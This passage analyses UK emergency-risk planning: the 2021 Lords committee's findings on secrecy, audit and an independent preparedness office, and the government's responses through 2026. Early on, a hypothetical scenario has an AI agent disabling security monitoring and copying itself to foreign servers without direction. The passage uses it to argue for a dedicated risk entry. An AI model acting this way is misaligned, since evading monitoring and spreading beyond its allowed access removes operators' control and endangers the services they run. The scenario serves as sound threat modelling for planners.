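The Chronic Risks Analysis has a sample scenario in which criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Attacks become more frequent and more severe, and firms cannot find enough skilled security staff. The chronic label works well here because the remedy is years of training and better security. When an attack does shut down a hospital's computers, the staff have to isolate the machines, restore the backups and send ambulances elsewhere, whether or not AI helped design the ransomware.

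An attack designed with AI might still be larger than planners expected and spread to hundreds of organisations at once. Officials could account for that by making the existing cyber-attack scenario more severe, so they would not need a separate entry for AI.

In a hypothetical case, a software company gives an AI agent wide access to the systems it runs for several energy suppliers. The agent starts switching off security monitoring that gets in the way of its task, and copies itself to rented servers in two other countries. Nobody is directing it, and the suppliers' billing and fault-reporting systems depend on the same model as the agent.

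Some of the response would be ordinary cyber security, such as cutting off the agent's access and checking what it had changed. Other parts would be less familiar. Responders would need the model's developer to explain what the agent could do and to help find the copies. They might have to ask foreign governments or cloud companies to shut down servers, with no criminal group to investigate. Withdrawing the model altogether could stop the agent but also disable working services, perhaps for customers outside the energy sector.

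It is also unclear who would be in charge. The science department knows most about AI, the energy department is responsible for the suppliers, and the agent's behaviour would look like a cyber-attack to many officials. The committee found in 2021 that departments tended to neglect risks for which another department had the lead. Here, each department could reasonably think another was leading. Listing the risk as acute would force the government to choose a lead department before the emergency.

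The invented case therefore supports a narrow acute entry for an AI system that its operators cannot control, but not moving AI as a whole out of the chronic list. The ransomware example shows that much of the harm from AI needs no emergency plan of its own. The new entry would achieve little if officials treated it as they treated the 2018 biological strategy. They could test whether the entry is needed by working through a case like this one with the departments involved, the developer and a cloud company, and checking whether the departments' existing cyber plans specify who can order a shutdown.

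## Openness and independent scrutiny

An AI developer or a cloud company can help test a government's emergency plans only if officials let it see them. In 2021 few outsiders could see much of the UK government's plans. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee thought that secrecy kept experts and local responders from checking the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and that departments' preparations went largely unaudited. It also thought that ministers and the Treasury gained little by spending on disasters unlikely to happen during the government's term. It concluded that a body outside the departments had to do the checking.

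### What secrecy prevented

Officials compiled the NSRA largely in private. Nine expert groups examined risks that crossed departmental boundaries, but it was hard to find out who belonged to them, and much of the scrutiny came from people the government employed or had appointed. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge, told the committee that finding a way to add independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round".

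Ian Lisk, who chaired the Natural Hazards Partnership, a consortium of public bodies that checked parts of the NSRA, said some member agencies lacked the security clearance for a full review. Tim Watson, a cyber security professor at Warwick, complained that officials tended to bring in an expert when they felt they needed one. He wanted standing teams from government, universities and business whose members would get to know each other.

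Outsiders might also have raised subjects that officials avoided. Hargreaves called the process "pleasingly free of any sense of political interference", but Lord O'Donnell, a former Cabinet Secretary, said the government did too little to evaluate the consequences of major political decisions and constitutional changes. Ministers sign off the list of national risks, so officials will find it hard to include a minister's main policy on it.

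In the Lords debate of 12 January 2023 (reproduced by Parallel Parliament), Baroness Twycross, who chaired the London Resilience Forum, said that local forums often had to plan for a risk without knowing the government's planning assumptions or the basis for them. For example, a forum cannot work out how much generator fuel its hospitals need if it does not know whether the government expects a power cut to last two days or ten.

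### The case for secrecy

The committee accepted that the government has to keep some things secret. A detailed account of how terrorists might attack the electricity grid, and how badly the country would cope, would be useful to terrorists. One witness argued that this reasoning did not cover non-malicious risks, where secrecy mainly protected official assumptions from challenge. (The committee's text credits the remark to David Blagden, a security lecturer at Exeter, and its footnote to Charlotte Pickles, who ran the think tank Reform.)

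Malicious and non-malicious risks are harder to separate in practice. A map of the transformers that a solar storm would destroy could also serve as a list of targets for an attacker. It makes more sense to decide what to withhold based on what a particular passage would reveal than on whether the hazard is malicious, and the committee's proposed exemption for a "direct national security risk" allows for that. But the committee did not say who would decide when the exemption applies. It suspected that officials sometimes kept information secret because they feared criticism, and the same officials could use the exemption to withhold a good deal.

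The report said that officials who withhold the analysis of a threat from local planners should still tell them its possible consequences. A hospital, for example, can prepare for a power cut without knowing who might cause it, but it needs to know how long the power might be off.

### Plans that went unchecked

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat could not audit departments. The National Audit Office could investigate preparedness as a question of public spending, and the committee wanted it to continue. The committee also wanted yearly audits of departments' preparations, in which auditors would look for failures to invest and estimate what those failures had cost. Ministers would sign the reports and lay them before Parliament.

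In the 2023 debate, Baroness Brinton, the Liberal Democrats' health spokesperson during the pandemic, gave an example of what can happen without such checks. She listed seven exercises and reports from 2015 to 2018, on Ebola, MERS, influenza and other infections, which an NHS doctor, Moosa Qureshi, could read and publish only after bringing a series of legal challenges. She complained that officials had done the work and then failed to use it when Covid arrived. Earlier publication would have let doctors and MPs ask what had been done about each lesson, though it would not have forced anyone to act.

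In its reply of 17 March 2022, the Cabinet Office agreed that it needed stronger assurance and promised to pilot an approach based on common standards. Its *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), published on 26 November, sets a single baseline for resilience at national level. Outsiders can now hold departments to a published standard, but the Cabinet Office set it. The committee wanted an independent body to set the standards and check whether departments met them.

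### Why governments put preparation off

David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman pointed out that any one major disaster is unlikely to happen during a given government's term. Ministers therefore gain little by preparing for it, and may look wasteful if it never comes. Ministers who consider each risk separately can find a sensible reason to neglect it, but with ten independent risks that each have a 1% chance a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a five-year term is about 40%.

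The Treasury's discounting rules add to the problem. At the standard rate of 3.5% a year, £100 million saved thirty years from now counts as about £36 million today. This is an obstacle to spending on slow problems such as rising seas. It matters less for sudden disasters such as solar storms, which could come next year as easily as in thirty years, so protection has some expected benefit from the start. For such disasters, political incentives are probably the bigger difficulty. Dame Margaret Beckett, a former Cabinet minister, said the hardest thing was to get the Treasury to look past "this year's Budget or next year's Budget".

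Governments spend on prevention when a recent disaster has shown the need for it. Westminster Brief records that a minister presenting the government's Resilience Action Plan to the Commons in July 2025 pointed to £1 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. That funding is welcome, but it came after a pandemic, and the committee was more worried about disasters that nobody in office has lived through.

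Some witnesses wanted a minister for resilience. Sir Oliver Letwin, who had once held that responsibility, thought such a minister would be underfunded for the usual reasons and would never be senior enough to challenge the Chancellor and the Prime Minister. The committee agreed and said the existing Cabinet structure could not deliver the changes it wanted.

### The office that ministers declined to create

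The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, a public body outside any department, under a new Government Chief Risk Officer. The Office would assess how well prepared the country was, set standards, audit departments and commission research. A standing council of experts would challenge its work. The Office would also keep a digital library of lessons from every major exercise and emergency. Officials, local responders, the devolved administrations and parliamentarians would have access to the library, but the committee did not propose public access.

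The Office would have had no more power over the Treasury than Letwin's minister, but it could have made neglect public before a disaster. In the 2023 debate, Lord Browne and Lord Rees both suggested the Climate Change Committee as a model, an independent statutory body that reports to Parliament on how well the country is adapting to climate change. It is an awkward example because thirteen years of independent scrutiny had not solved the problem. The 2021 report cites the Climate Change Committee's finding that adaptation had not kept pace with the risk, although the UK had the capacity and resources to respond.

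Lord Berkeley suggested copying the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which gives large government projects traffic-light ratings. He added that a new communications system for the emergency services had been on the Authority's list for nine years and still did not work. Published audits are useful because Parliament cannot press ministers about failures it does not know of, but they do less to remedy a lack of money than the committee implied.

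The Cabinet Office agreed in 2022 with the aim of stronger accountability, but deferred a decision on the proposed Office and Chief Risk Officer. It wanted to wait for a review of crisis capabilities and for the Covid-19 Inquiry, and it worried that a new body might weaken the accountability of those who managed each risk. That objection is less convincing against a body that audits departments' planning than against one that takes it over, because an audited department would still have to answer for the results.

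Ministers made their decision without waiting for the Inquiry. Baroness Neville-Rolfe told the Lords in January 2023 that the government had chosen not to establish a new body, and that existing committees were the best way to hold departments to account. She pointed to the Resilience Framework, published the month before, in which the government promised an annual statement to Parliament, a training academy, more outside advice and a new head of resilience in the Cabinet Office. Ministers had already appointed the head of resilience by the time of the debate.

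Members of the 2021 committee disagreed about how far the framework went. Lord Arbuthnot called it a good start but "shy" about independent challenge. Lord Clement-Jones doubted that the head of resilience would have any real power over lead departments. Lord Robertson thought the framework had addressed both the secrecy and the lack of challenge, provided that ministers acted on it.

In the first report of her UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, Baroness Hallett found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and that its risk assessment relied too heavily on a single reasonable worst-case scenario. She also recommended an independent statutory body to advise on emergency preparedness and assess it across the whole system. This body was similar to the Office that Arbuthnot's committee had proposed and ministers had already rejected, though the committee had not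 specified that its Office should be statutory. The government replied in January 2025 without committing to create the body.

A witness told a parliamentary committee that the chief risk officer "has not happened". For a serious risk such as a new pathogen, the witness wanted someone with real powers outside the responsible department to oversee its work. The witness also wanted independent experts, accountable to Parliament, to scrutinise both the department and its overseer. A strong head of resilience could oversee the department but could not provide the independent scrutiny. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which Arbuthnot had joined, could not establish which departments were responsible for which parts of national security, and doubted that the Cabinet Office's oversight was robust enough.

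### Publication

The committee wanted officials to publish the contents of the Official-Sensitive NSRA unless this posed a direct risk to national security, so officials would have to justify withholding a passage. The Cabinet Office agreed to share as much as possible, but on the principle that information should reach "all those who need it for awareness or action", which requires readers to show that they need it. A county emergency planner would qualify, but a statistician who suspected that the likelihood scores were wrong might not, although she could provide the challenge that Hargreaves said was missing.

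The public National Risk Register (NRR) was a poor substitute. Lord Harris of Haringey, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, noted that it mentioned £5 billion or £6 billion of spending on flood relief but gave readers no way to judge whether this was the right sum. To make the register more useful to households, the committee proposed an easy-to-navigate website, with practical advice and updates as threats changed, and a continuing media campaign to publicise it.

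The Cabinet Office accepted this in principle. In the 2023 debate Neville-Rolfe promised a more detailed register, and the edition that followed in August covered 89 risks, compared with 38 in 2020. This made the system more open, but readers saw the results only after officials had finished the assessment. Neville-Rolfe cited the UK Resilience Forum, whose next meeting another minister was due to chair, as an example of how the government was bringing in more independent challenge.

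The government launched its promised public campaign, a three-year effort called Be Ready, in October 2026. In *Action stations*, Driscoll (2026) wished the campaign luck but noted that it came four and a half years after Russia put its nuclear forces on alert. Most of the friends he asked doubted they could manage for several days without power or shops.

### Parliament and the ministerial subcommittee

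The Cabinet Office fully accepted the recommendation that both Houses debate the NSRA every year, but in the Resilience Framework ministers then promised an annual statement on resilience. Harris warned that this could become formulaic and asked for a yearly debate on it in both Houses. The proposal to debate the NSRA also depended on its publication, because members cannot usefully debate an assessment they have not read. Ministers made the 2026 statement in July, the same month that the UK government published its progress report on the action plan.

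The committee also wanted a new joint committee of both Houses with access to the NSRA. The government said it would welcome the scrutiny but committed itself to very little.

Ministers moved fastest on the subcommittee of the National Security Council. By March 2022 they had set up a replacement, National Security Ministers, which the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster would chair for discussions of resilience. Ten months later Neville-Rolfe announced that they were establishing another subcommittee specifically for resilience. Browne asked how the government would protect such structures from future "consolidations" like the one that abolished the original subcommittee in 2019. A Prime Minister can dissolve a Cabinet committee without asking Parliament. In November 2026 a new House of Lords committee was still recommending a National Security Council subcommittee on resilience, chaired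 by a Cabinet minister.

### How much of this the 2021 report caused

The strongest evidence of the committee's influence concerns the NSRA. According to Parallel Parliament, Neville-Rolfe said that recommendations from the committee had informed the changes to the NSRA, though she gave equal credit to the Royal Academy of Engineering. Browne said in the debate that Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for the Resilience Framework, had acknowledged in a letter to peers that the framework built on the committee's work.

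However, the government had promised a resilience strategy in March 2021, nine months before the committee reported, so the framework was not the committee's idea. The Cabinet Office also said that it had identified many of the same improvements through its own reviews. Robertson did not believe this, and said that neither the two ministers the committee dealt with nor their officials had seemed to treat the problems with enough urgency.

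He may well have been right about the urgency, but the government has the better case on independent challenge. Hargreaves had called it a priority in his evidence, and his secretariat commissioned the engineers' review in January 2021, when the inquiry had barely begun.

The link between the committee's report and the later changes is weaker. The Be Ready campaign and the new standards for departments resemble what the committee asked for, but by then the Covid-19 Inquiry and the war in Ukraine had given ministers other reasons to act.

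### A minister after all

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee, led by Baroness Coussins, published its report on 16 November 2026. It called the government complacent and recommended a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a Chief Resilience Officer to support that minister, and a head of preparedness in each department. Some of its criticisms repeated those in the 2021 report. According to UK Parliament, the committee found that the government had not communicated risks openly or consistently enough. It also told ministers to stop being "squeamish" with the public. Ford (2026) reported in *Lords inquiry finds councils left out of emergency planning* that the committee thought central government was holding back councils' preparations.

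The Chief Resilience Officer has a similar title to the Chief Risk Officer proposed in 2021 but would do a different job. Arbuthnot's committee wanted someone outside the departments to audit them, while Coussins's committee wants a permanent secretary, the highest rank of civil servant, to help a minister run the system. Rees had already argued in 2023 for both a full-time Cabinet minister and an independent institute, so the two ideas are compatible.

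Letwin's objection still applies to the new minister, who would sit in Cabinet but have to ask the Chancellor for money. The House of Lords committee's proposal that the Prime Minister make the annual statement on resilience addresses this objection better. Only the Prime Minister can overrule the Chancellor, and a Prime Minister who had to defend the country's preparations every year would have more reason to do so.

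Parliament would still need a way to check what the Prime Minister told it. The committee's headline recommendation that comes closest to providing one is regular publication of the UK's performance against seven NATO commitments on civil preparedness, which the UK signed up to in 2016. Outsiders could use the results to follow progress from year to year, but the government would be assessing itself, as the headline recommendations do not include an independent auditor.
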